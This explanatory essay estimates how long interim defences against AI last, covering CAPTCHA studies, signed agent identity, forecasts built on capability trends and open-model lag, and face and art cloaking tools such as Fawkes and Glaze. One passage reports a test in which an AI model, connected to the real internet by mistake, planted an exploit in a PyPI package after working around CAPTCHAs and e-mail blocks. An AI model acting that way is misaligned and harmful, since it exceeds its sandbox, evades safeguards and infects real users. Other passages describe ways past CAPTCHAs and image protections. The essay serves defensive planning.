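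Wang and colleagues then rebuilt one of the puzzles that AI could already solve. The original asked visitors to pick the pictures that showed a certain animal, which GPT-5 managed more than 95% of the time. In the new version, they must click within 15 pixels of every visible eye of the animal, and some of the animals stand in profile. The researchers report in their summary that success fell from over 95% to zero. That is true of GPT-5 and three other models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still passed 23.3% of the time and Qwen3-VL 20%. An attacker will use a model that works, and at 23.3%, three tries give a 55% chance of getting in. The researchers say that the new version remains easy for people, but they report no test of this, and clicking that precisely may not be easy on a phone or with an unsteady hand.

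The study did test a more persistent attacker on the hard puzzles, which too few studies in this field do. GPT-5 had three tries and could remember its earlier failures and change its approach. Across nine hard types it succeeded in 24.4% of rounds, against the 21.0% expected from independent tries. With only five rounds per type, the result rules out a collapse of the defence but not a moderate improvement by the attacker. Worked examples had more effect on one type, a puzzle about rotating a picture, where two solved examples raised GPT-5's pass rate from zero to 50%. The study left out purpose-built solvers and human helpers.

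Wang and colleagues suggested that their hard puzzle types were better candidates for long-lived use, but at least one of them soon looked less durable. GPT-5 had passed 10% of the puzzles that ask the visitor to click icons in order. In June 2026, Song and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 55.5% pass rate on a similar task. The comparison is rough because the pictures differed and Song and colleagues' agents could look at the page again after each click.

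### Puzzles built to defeat agents

Liu and colleagues published 27 puzzle types in February 2026. Some use a shape that is visible only while it moves, and others require the visitor to drag pieces into place or keep count over several steps. The researchers kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and cheap model, passed fewer than 30% of a trial set while people passed more than 90%. That model's low scores are therefore partly a result of the selection. The other models' low scores are better evidence, since nobody picked the puzzles to defeat them.

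GPT-5.2 scored best, passing eight of 135 puzzles. Its run cost $3,122, or about $390 per pass. Gemini 3 Flash passed about half as often, and its run cost $6.50 in total. Liu and colleagues conclude that attacks would ruin the attacker financially, but that holds for an attacker who chooses the most expensive model.

| Solver | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired people, ordinary puzzles | 0.5 to 2 cents | 80 to 90% | 0.6 to 2.5 cents |
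| Gemini 3 Flash, new puzzles | about 1.3 cents | 3.2% | about 39 cents |
| GPT-5.2, new puzzles | about $23 | 5.9% | about $390 |

The figures for Gemini 3 Flash assume that the bill covers the full set of 519 puzzles. Even 39 cents would put off most spammers. But people can solve the new puzzles, so solving services can sell those solutions too. They may well charge more for half a minute's work than for a few seconds', but they are unlikely to charge as much as 39 cents. The new puzzles make software more expensive than human solvers again, which gives the site back the protection it had when software couldn't solve CAPTCHAs at all.

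That depends on every type of puzzle in the set resisting attack. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a hint for each type, written by a stronger model that had read the puzzle's code. Overall success doubled to 6.4%, a rate at which the researchers consider the set robust. Nearly all of the gain came from one type, in which the visitor clicks red dots as they appear. Success on that type rose from 15% to 100%. If a site serves all 27 types at random and lets visitors ask for a different puzzle, an attacker can keep asking until the red dots come up. A pass would then cost little more than a single attempt, which is about what people charge to solve a puzzle. The average success rate is therefore the wrong number to plan with, and the site's owner should find the type that AI solves most often and drop it.

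*Perceptual Gaps*, the 2026 paper on another family of puzzles, shows a different way to overestimate a defence. Its puzzles spell out a random string in ASCII art, large letters made of keyboard characters. None of the general models tested read any of 500 puzzles correctly. But the puzzles come from a public program with about 50 fonts, and an attacker could use the same program to produce every letter in every font, then match the shapes without AI. The models' failure is therefore little evidence that the puzzles would stop someone who can write a short script.

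### Conflicting reports in September 2026

In September 2026 two stories about AI and CAPTCHAs seemed to point in opposite directions. One came from an April test of the hacking ability of Mythos 5, a model to which Anthropic restricts access. Anthropic had told the model that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. According to Infobae's *Anthropic revela el punto débil de sus agentes de IA rebeldes* (2026), the model decided to hide an exploit in a Python package that its target's users would probably download. To publish the package it needed an account with PyPI, the public index of Python software, and PyPI's sign-up page had a CAPTCHA.

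*AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a model's 1,022-page transcript. Colin Fraser, a data scientist who read it, estimated that about 95% of it was spent on CAPTCHAs. The model couldn't decide which shape differed from the others. It also failed on letters and pictures of animals, and took so long on one challenge that it timed out.

The puzzle didn't keep the model out. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you* reports that the model passed after working out that it had to move between steps before a security token expired. It then published its package, and 15 entities downloaded the malicious code. Infobae reports that the model had also needed an e-mail address and a telephone number to confirm it, and had failed a slider puzzle while trying to get a number. It got around this by finding an e-mail provider that PyPI didn't block.

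One such run shows that the puzzle could slow an attack but not reliably prevent it, though it can't give a success rate. If Fraser's offhand estimate is about right, the CAPTCHAs made the attack take twenty times as long. That would matter to a spammer who wants a million accounts, but much less to someone who wants one account from which to infect many companies. Some of the trouble had little to do with vision. The model lost track of a window that had opened and ran out of time, and a developer could fix both problems with ordinary software around the model.

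Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, passed on unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game by Neal Agarwal that makes fun of CAPTCHAs. He presented these reports alongside the Anthropic transcript and said it was hard to know what to believe.

Both can be true, since they concern different models, five months apart, on different puzzles. If the Astra reports are accurate, they show that one model can get through a wide variety of puzzles at least once, including some that people have failed (one of Schneier's readers couldn't get past the fourth level). But players of the game can find an answer by trial and error, and a real site may block a visitor who tries that. Nobody can calculate a cost per pass from a finished game without knowing the number of attempts and the total bill.

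Vendors' own figures need similar care, because a company that compares its own product with others chooses the models, the rivals and the settings. If it also runs each model only 20 times on each puzzle, a model that fails all 20 could still have a true success rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At $0.002 per attempt, a puzzle that seemed too expensive for anyone to attack could then cost under 2 cents, on average, to solve.

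### Scoring behaviour

According to *Perceptual Gaps*, the usual arrangement is now Google's, in which only visitors with suspicious behaviour get a puzzle. The third version of Google's reCAPTCHA, released in 2018, normally shows no puzzle and instead gives the site a score for each visitor.

Song and colleagues measured what such checks can add. Their test records the clicks and drags an agent uses to reach its answer, and applies rules suited to each puzzle. A slider has to travel across the screen without jumping, and clicks must not all land at the same distance and direction from the centre of their targets. An agent also fails if it repeats the same wrong selection several times. On the eight types of puzzle with these rules, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.0% when only the answer had to be correct, and 23.8% when the record also had to be acceptable. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with the rules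 applied, at 45.0%. The effect is clearest on the slider puzzle, where Opus 4.6 put the slider in the right place 98% of the time but passed only 10% of the time under the rules.

These figures come from a simulator and from agents that made no special effort to look human. An attacker who knows the rules can write a few lines of code that move the slider along a wobbly path and scatter the clicks slightly. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which programs learned human-like movement and got past behavioural checks. Song and colleagues' results cover only models, so they don't show how many real visitors the same rules would reject. People who use a keyboard or an assistive device instead of a mouse also leave unusual records.

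A defence that watches an account over weeks or months is harder to fool, since the attacker has to keep up the act and pay for it all that time. *Perceptual Gaps* notes that this kind of monitoring does nothing about an attack that needs only one visit, and is no use on sites where people don't have lasting accounts.

### Signed identity for agents

All these methods try to tell people from programs, but that distinction is becoming less useful to sites. A customer may send an AI agent to buy a ticket, and a site that blocks the agent loses the sale. The site needs to know who is responsible for the visitor's actions.

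Signed identity lets a website verify which company operates an agent. The company publishes a public key, and its agent signs each request with the matching private key. The site checks the signature with the public key. HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 internet standard, specifies how to sign web requests this way. Even with a better model, an impostor can't forge the signature without the private key, so it is a hard barrier to posing as a known company's agent unless that company loses its key. The site can also use the verified identity to set limits for each operator and block any whose agents misbehave.

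The signature proves where an agent comes from, but not what its user intends. It also works only for agents whose operators want the site to recognise them. A spammer leaves the signature off and has the program pose as a person, so the site still has to judge unsigned visitors, and the old price calculation applies to them. If signed agents become common, though, a site can treat unsigned automation more harshly without turning away legitimate customers.

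For people, the nearest equivalent is Privacy Pass, a system of anonymous tokens. A visitor proves once that they are a person and receives tokens that other sites accept without learning who the visitor is. Its weakness, as *Perceptual Gaps* points out, is that a person can hand the tokens to an AI agent. Removing the anonymity would discourage that, but would let companies track people across sites. A token that people can pass on also has a market price, as a solved puzzle does, set by what its owner will accept for it.

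The site could also charge a fee. A fee of 2 cents deters the same attackers as a puzzle that costs 2 cents to pass, and it doesn't get weaker when AI improves. *Perceptual Gaps* rejects payment because it would shut out people who can't afford it or can't pay online. Its third suggestion is a task that takes a machine a lot of computing to solve, so that the attacker has to pay for electricity and hardware. Such a task lasts longer as a defence than a puzzle that no model can yet do, but the attacker's cost still falls as models get cheaper to run.

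## Estimating how long the limit will last

Before paying for a defence, its owner needs to know roughly how many months it will last. Nobody can predict the date it will fail, but public tests of AI systems are good enough to estimate a range.

The estimate requires four numbers. The first two are levels of ability on the same test: the level at which an attack becomes worthwhile and the level the best models have reached. The third is how fast models are improving on that test. The fourth is the *access lag*, the time between when an AI system first has an ability and when attackers can use that ability.

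Many tests rate a task by the time a human expert would need for it. If the attack takes an expert *H* hours, the best models manage tasks of *h* hours, that length doubles every *d* months, and the access lag is *a* months, then

months left = *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*) + *a*

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. If an attack takes an expert 32 hours and the best models can do 8-hour tasks, two doublings remain, from 8 to 16 hours and from 16 to 32.

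| Assumptions | Months left |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months, access lag of 4 months | 12 |
| Doubling every 4 months, access lag of 7 months | 15 |
| Doubling every 7 months, access lag of 4 months | 18 |
| Doubling every 7 months, access lag of 7 months | 21 |
| Doubling every 4 months, no access lag | 8 |

The doubling time matters more than the lag here because the estimate includes it once for each remaining doubling. With two doublings left, raising the doubling time from four months to seven adds six months to the estimate, while lengthening the lag by three months adds three. For an attack five doublings away, the slower doubling would add 15 months and the longer lag three. When only one doubling remains, the two matter equally.

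The owner should write down "12 to 21 months" with the assumptions beside it, so that somebody can redo the calculation when a new model comes out. The months run from the day of the estimate, so a defence that takes four months to install would have a useful life of 8 to 17 months.

### Choosing the test and the level

The research non-profit METR developed the best-known measure of this kind. A model's *50% time horizon* is the time a human expert would need for tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth but very different time horizons in other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer.

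The choice of test is therefore a bigger source of error than either rate in the table. If AI is eight times better at the tasks in the test than at the task the attacker needs, the owner starts the calculation three doublings too far along. The estimate is then 12 months too short at the faster rate and 21 months too short at the slower one. For an attack on a company network, a simulated network is a closer test than a set of programming tasks. For a picture puzzle, a test of spatial reasoning is closer than either.

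The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is also a convention, and an attacker may need less. METR fits a curve that gives a model's chance of success at each task length. Suppose a model with an 8-hour horizon succeeds at 2-hour tasks 80% of the time. The curve is symmetrical around the horizon when task length is measured in doublings, so the same model would succeed at 32-hour tasks about 20% of the time. An attacker who accepts one success in five could use it for 32-hour tasks without waiting for the horizon to double twice.

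Retrying doesn't help against every target, though. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker targeting one company may therefore never get in, but one who can choose among thousands will find some that the model can break into.

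The expert in METR's measure is a skilled newcomer, such as a contractor who has never seen the system. That suits this estimate, since most attackers are also new to the systems they attack. But METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria, and its researchers found that AI does worse on messier work. A real network with people watching it is messy, so an estimate from these tasks may somewhat underestimate how long the limit will last.

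### How fast the models improve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January METR (2026) repeated the work with more long tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The older set of tasks gave 109 days, so the estimate depends partly on which tasks are in the test. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In March it corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements.

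Two groups have separately measured AI's hacking ability. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a task as within reach when a model succeeds 80% of the time. The research group Lyptus used 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
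|---|---|---|
| METR's original paper, software, 50% success | since 2019 | about 7 months |
| METR, newer tasks, 50% success | since 2024 | 89 days |
| METR's data at 80% success, calculated by AISI | since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| AISI, hacking, 80% success | since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, hacking, reported by The Decoder | since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, hacking, reported by The Decoder | since 2024 | 5.7 months |

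The figures since 2024 are a better guide to the next year than the longer averages, but the recent pace may not last. Developers have been devoting more of their computing power to reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and they can't raise that share indefinitely.

So far, most estimates have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model of April 2026, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI says it can't yet tell whether they are an exception or the start of a faster trend.

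How long the limit will last is hard to estimate, partly because the tests are running out of difficult tasks. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The attack in the example takes 32 hours, so neither set of tasks could reliably show when models become able to complete work of that length.

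Tests that report a percentage need different treatment, because a score can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player must work out, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for the newer game-like CAPTCHAs. People can solve all of the games. When the test was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness, the software that connects every developer's model to the games in the same way.

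If every task in a test is slightly too hard, a model scores close to zero until shortly before it can do many of them. A limit can therefore end soon after a score as low as the 0.50% in March, even though an owner who saw that score might reasonably have expected the limit to last for years. How long comparable tests have lasted is a safer guide. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that scores on the organisation's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

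### When attackers get the ability

If the best model is on sale and its developer doesn't block the task, the access lag is zero. Reading a puzzle or summarising a stranger's forum posts looks like ordinary work, so an attacker can pay for it. Developers do try to block tasks such as writing exploits, but an attacker may still find a prompt that gets past the block, or can wait for an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run, and whose safeguards the user can remove.

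Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, compared with three months in its previous study. It counts an open model as having caught up once an older record holder is no longer significantly better than it. If Epoch required a higher score, the lag would be six months.

Even that may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI also points out that closed developers don't always release their best models.

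AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched the best closed models of February on short tasks. On a long attack against a simulated network, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the lag on its hacking index at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3.

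The ability to do the hardest tasks may take longer to reach open models. AISI says its figures don't show whether open models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, the open model Kimi K3 failed at the most advanced stages of exploit writing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Still, by late October Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

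An ability is often cheaper by the time it reaches open models. On tasks that both could do reliably, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a defence depends on price, its owner should use the open model's price for the months after the lag.

If the 32-hour attack is a hacking task, the two hacking trends since 2024 and Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months give an estimate of about 15 to 18 months. METR's 89-day doubling time with no lag would give six months, and the slowest trend in the table with a seven-month lag would give 27. The most reasonable starting point is 15 to 18 months, but an owner whose attackers can use the best model directly should drop the lag, which leaves 9 to 11 months.

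### Restricted release and the adaptation buffer

A developer can lengthen the access lag by restricting who may use a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing, its programme for the selected partners, began on 7 April 2026 and included up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of the rise may come from the extra spending rather than the better model.

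One developer's restraint helps only until a rival releases something comparable. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Glasswing began. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in three of ten runs, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. Glasswing members therefore had a head start of little more than two weeks on that task, unless OpenAI's safeguards stopped attackers from using the ability. Their head start was longer on exploit writing, because the version of Mythos Preview they received was well ahead of GPT-5.5.

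The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this kind of head start an *adaptation buffer*, a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She argues that although the best model gets more expensive to train each year, reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Within a couple of years, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming computer. Keeping that ability from attackers permanently would take increasingly intrusive controls, so Toner recommends delaying its spread and using the time to strengthen defences.

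To lengthen the buffer, she suggests that developers hold back open versions of new models and that researchers get better at forecasting dangerous abilities. A good forecast makes the buffer longer than the access lag, because preparation can start before any model has the ability. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a related case for adapting to AI, because controlling its spread blocks beneficial uses and becomes less practical as more companies build it.

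People who favour lasting restrictions reply that a single attack with a new germ could kill millions, so a few months' warning isn't enough. Toner concedes that the buffer could be too short or the necessary changes too hard. New techniques might also make already widespread models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer for that ability. Others think the buffer matters less, because defenders can use the best models against attackers who have older ones. Toner accepts that this can work in some cases. But organisations still have to install the fixes a better model finds, which usually takes weeks. The owner of an interim defence gains from the buffer only if the replacement can be in place before the buffer ends.

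### Why estimates fail

Averages can hide a jump in one ability. Epoch AI puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its hacking index, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A seven-month jump by the models in the example would shorten the 12 months to five. A 13-month jump would take them past the 32-hour level at once, leaving only the access lag. Performance on a single task can change even more abruptly, as with the tile puzzle that one Claude model never solved and a closely related model nearly always solved.

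A model's abilities can also emerge months after its release, when people give it better tools, better instructions or more computing time. Lyptus measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex with a budget of two million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. With ten million, the horizon was 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, and an attacker could get it immediately by paying for a longer run. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that included memory-management features OpenAI had designed.

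AISI limits the models it tests to 2.5 million tokens a task so that it can compare them over time, and says that this understates what they can do. Tests under constant conditions are therefore best for estimating how fast models are improving. To estimate what they can do now, owners should use the best result achieved with any tools and budget that an attacker could have.

Even the best published result may be out of date. Developers have unreleased models, and METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. An unreleased model doesn't help outside attackers yet, but its release can give them several months of expected progress in one day. A model can also improve without getting a new name. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten runs, up from three for the earlier version, and became the first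 model to finish a second simulated attack.

Specialists have also underestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a researcher at METR, describes a forecast for software engineering in 2026. The best measured time horizon was then about five hours, and the old trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Within about a month, the researcher thought the forecast was much too cautious. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar error. On tasks done without writing out any reasoning, a model reached roughly the level in September 2026 that the researchers had expected by the end of the decade.

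Some weaknesses last longer than general progress would suggest. Mythos 5 was among the strongest hacking models in the world when it got stuck on a puzzle about which shape was different. An owner who relied on a general index of AI ability would have expected the puzzle to fail sooner. But such a weakness may survive only because no developer has had a reason to train a model on the task. It could disappear soon after one does, and the trend in general ability would not show this in advance.

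## Judging how the defence will fail and what failure exposes

Two defences with the same useful life can leave their owners in very different positions when it ends. When a sign-up puzzle stops working, the site gets junk accounts and its staff delete them. When a tool that hides people from face recognition stops working, strangers may be able to identify its users with the help of pictures they posted years earlier. Before relying on a defence, its owner should therefore ask three questions:

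1. Will the protection fade over time, or disappear all at once?
2. Will the owner notice?
3. Will the failure affect only the future, or also expose what the defence protected earlier?

A gradual failure leaves some time to react, provided somebody is watching. The *detection lag* is the time between when a defence fails and when its owner finds out. A *retroactive failure* is one that also exposes what the defence protected earlier.

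If a failure affects only the future, damage builds up until the owner notices, so noticing sooner reduces the loss. With a retroactive failure, the potential damage grows while the defence is still working, because every picture posted under its protection could be exposed later. Noticing the failure at once doesn't protect the pictures already posted. The same is true of encrypted messages that an eavesdropper records now and keeps until he can read them.

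### Why software defences often fail abruptly

Once somebody publishes an attack program or a developer releases a better model, attackers everywhere can use it the same day, often without any skill. A new way to pick a lock spreads more slowly, because each burglar has to learn it and then go to each door. The users of a popular security tool also all rely on the same method, so a technique that defeats it for one picture may defeat it for millions.

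This has happened to tools that protect pictures by adding faint changes to them. Attackers used to need a removal program designed for the particular tool. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with an instruction such as "Denoise the image". Across eight case studies, this weakened or removed the protection of six schemes. In four of the studies they also tried specialised removal programs, and the ordinary models generally did better. One exception was a watermark-removal program, which outperformed them when it also cropped the picture.

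Newer models were also better at defeating these schemes. One of the schemes, UnGANable, is meant to stop people from manipulating portraits. An older open model, SDXL, defeated it for 64% of portraits, and the newer SD3 for 78%. An attacker gets that improvement as soon as they upgrade, even if no developer was trying to break portrait protection.

Some defences fail gradually. The price of getting past a website puzzle can fall over several years, and a removal method that exists in a laboratory may take a while to reach attackers. LightShed, a program that strips protective changes from art, is available only to researchers who apply for the code, according to its project page. This delays attackers who want LightShed, but doesn't stop them from trying to remove the changes by typing an instruction into an image editor.

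### Face cloaks and who has to move first

Fawkes and LowKey are free tools that alter photographs of faces to hinder face recognition, an approach often called cloaking. A face-recognition company copies pictures from the web together with the names attached to them. Its model turns each face into a list of numbers, and pictures of the same person get similar lists. To identify a stranger in a new photograph, the company looks for the stored picture whose list is closest to the new one.

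A cloak changes a picture so slightly that friends hardly notice, but the model produces very different numbers for it than for the original. A street camera's later picture of the same person then doesn't match the cloaked ones stored under their name. The toolmaker can't see the company's model, so the tool calculates its changes using publicly available models, in the hope that the changes will work on other models too.

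In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) describe this as a game in rounds. They object that earlier tests treated it as a single exchange, in which the user alters some pictures, the company trains a model and somebody checks the result. In each round of the game, the user posts new pictures, cloaked with whatever tool is available, and the company adds them to its collection. Both sides can change their methods between rounds, but the user can't change pictures the company already has.

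Suppose a user posts pictures cloaked with one tool in rounds 1 to 3 and switches to a better tool in round 4. In round 5 the company finds a model that the old tool doesn't fool. It can now ignore the pictures posted from round 4 onwards and rely on the older ones, so the better tool achieves nothing. The older pictures stay useful for years, since software can recognise a 30-year-old from pictures taken at 20. The company needs only one model that copes with one old cloak, so the user needs a cloak that will fool every model anyone builds over many years.

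For this reason the researchers reject the idea of an arms race in which each side keeps answering the other. The person who posts a picture has to commit to a cloak first, and the company chooses its model afterwards. The company can also download and study the cloaking tool, but users can't inspect the company's model, so they don't find out whether their cloaks work.

When someone tries to fool a camera in person, for example with specially patterned glasses, the advantage lies with them instead of the company. The company has to choose its model before the wearer walks past, and the wearer can change glasses if the old pair stops working. Both methods use similar mathematics, but only the posted picture stays in the company's collection.

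### How the cloaks failed

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the cloaks on FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. One celebrity played the user. The researchers treated 70% of that person's pictures as posted and cloaked them all at the tool's strongest setting. They then measured how often a model failed to name the person in the remaining, unaltered pictures. They repeated each test with 20 different celebrities and averaged the results.

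| Posted pictures | Recognition model | Failed to name the person |
|---|---|---|
| No cloak | WebFace, an older model | 8% |
| Fawkes or LowKey | WebFace | 55 to 77% |
| Fawkes or LowKey | WebFace, retrained on cloaked pictures | no more than for the average person |
| Fawkes 1.0 | Celeb1M, the model it targets | 100% |
| Half Fawkes 0.3, half Fawkes 1.0 | Celeb1M | 6% |
| LowKey | A model based on OpenAI's CLIP | 16% |

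Even before the retraining, the cloaks didn't hide people completely from WebFace. If recognition fails on 77% of photographs and the errors are independent, someone with five photographs of the user has a 73% chance of getting the right name at least once. The errors probably aren't independent, and the searcher would still have to pick out the right name from the wrong ones.

To build the retrained model, the researchers acted as an adaptive attacker. They ran the public tools on pictures of 265 other people and taught the model to treat the cloaked and plain versions of a face alike. This also worked for people whose pictures the model hadn't seen. A toolmaker might block this attack by giving each user a secret, random variation of the cloak, but nobody had managed this, and it wouldn't help against a company that waits for better models.

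The researchers' other method was to wait for newer models. Fawkes appeared in July 2020, and they report that it failed against MagFace, a model released in March 2021. The eight months between those dates are a poor measure of its useful life, because the original version, 0.3, had a substantial effect only on WebFace, the model it was built to fool. Version 1.0 worked against several more models, but it came out in April 2021, a month after MagFace, which defeated it. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a CLIP-based model. The researchers had built that model themselves from a system released in the same month as LowKey, and they knew of no company using anything similar.

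Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence that progress in AI is enough to weaken such protection. They altered ordinary photographs to fool four leading image-recognition models of 2015, then tested later models on the altered pictures. A model from December 2015 got 8% of them right. The best from 2018 got 49%, and one from October 2020 got 57%, compared with 83% on unaltered pictures. Progress was uneven, as one model from 2019 scored only 26%. The best score rose over five years, but a company that replaced a 2015 model with the 2020 one would get the whole improvement in a day. The defence can therefore fail suddenly for the people who depend on it, even if researchers have seen it weaken gradually.

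Updating Fawkes didn't protect earlier users. Against the Celeb1M model, the new version worked perfectly when all of a person's pictures had it, but when half still had the old version, the model made mistakes only 6% of the time. A single uncloaked picture also weakened the protection badly.

If a sturdier model is slightly worse on ordinary faces, a company can use its most accurate model first and turn to the sturdier one only when the first finds no close match. This works because a cloaked picture usually doesn't closely match anyone's face. In the researchers' tests, this approach kept the accuracy of the best model and removed most of the protection.

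These tests used tidy, correctly labelled pictures and only one cloaked person at a time, which may make recognition look easier than it is. But the researchers counted only the model's first guess, while police can work from a list of 50 candidates.

### When a cloak leaves its user less private

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also argue that the tools reduced some people's privacy. Suppose someone has kept her face off the internet because she fears face recognition. She hears about Fawkes, decides that it is now safe to post, and puts up 50 cloaked pictures. A few months later a company changes its model and can recognise her in the street. Without the tool, the company would have had no pictures of her to match.

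Critics of interim defences warn about this *false sense of security*, which harms only people who change their behaviour because of it. Someone who would have posted the same pictures anyway loses little by cloaking them and may gain some months in which recognition works less well. For someone who already had uncloaked pictures online, cloaking makes almost no difference.

The argument is sound for the cautious person, but nobody knows how many of Fawkes's users fit that description. The tool had 500,000 downloads by April 2021, but that count doesn't show what people would have posted without it, and the researchers didn't survey users. The researchers also warn that the police could single out people who had tried to hide, whatever those people believed. Their detector, trained on 25 people's pictures, recognised cloaked pictures of others with 99.8% accuracy.

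*FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) proposed a scheme to protect people whose unaltered pictures were already in a company's collection. Other users post decoys, which are pictures of themselves altered so that a model mistakes them for the person who needs protection. A search for that person then returns the decoys instead. With access to the company's model, the scheme needed two to four decoys for each unaltered picture. Under the right settings, it brought the identification rate below 10% on Microsoft's face-recognition service, whose model the researchers couldn't see.

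The company can get around the decoys by using only pictures from before the first cloaking tools appeared. Most people have such pictures, and even a perfect cloak would come too late to protect them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that only legislation can protect people from this kind of face recognition. A law can at least cover pictures a company copied years ago, which a new cloak can't protect.

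### Glaze and Nightshade

Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao of the University of Chicago, who worked on Fawkes, later helped create Glaze and Nightshade for artists. Glaze is meant to stop *style mimicry*, in which a forger trains an image generator on a few of an artist's works to produce new pictures in the same style. It changes a picture so that a model detects a different style. A charcoal portrait might register as an abstract painting, for example. Nightshade targets companies that collect training pictures in bulk. It makes a model learn false associations, such as between the word for one thing and the appearance of another.

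The artist has to commit first here too, because a forger can save the picture and wait for better AI. But Glaze also had a weakness that didn't depend on future AI. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, bypassed it and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, mostly with techniques older than the tools. The most effective was *noisy upscaling*, in which the forger adds random noise to the protected picture, then runs it through a program that enlarges pictures and cleans up noise. This also removes the artist's protective changes.

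The researchers imitated ten artists, using 18 protected pictures from each, and asked people to compare the results with imitations made from unprotected art. An even split would mean the protection had achieved nothing. For Glaze, people preferred the imitation from protected art 30% of the time when the forger did not try to bypass the tool, and typically 40% after noisy upscaling. When the researchers tried four bypass methods and kept the best picture each time, most artists had no measurable protection left.

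Glaze offered some protection against a careless forger, though less than its makers' tests had suggested, and it was weak against a careful one from the day it came out. The judges were paid online workers, because most of the artists the researchers approached didn't want to take part in a study that exposed flaws in the tools. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary people's opinions matter too, since many of them buy art. The protection also varied widely between artists, and the tools gave them no way to check how well it worked for their own style.

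Glaze's makers released version 2.1 in response. In their analysis of the attack, published on the Glaze website, they say the new version protects better, and that noisy upscaling works best on pictures with clear colours and smooth surfaces, such as cartoons. A few months later, *GLEAN* (2024) described a removal method trained on version 2.1 and reported promising results. Artists can apply the newest version to new work, but that doesn't protect pictures that forgers have already saved.

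Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) followed with *LightShed*. They ran the public tools on many pictures and trained a model to recognise the changes the tools make, extract them and subtract them from the picture. The model detected Nightshade almost perfectly and raised no false alarms on unprotected pictures in their test. They say it also works on Glaze.

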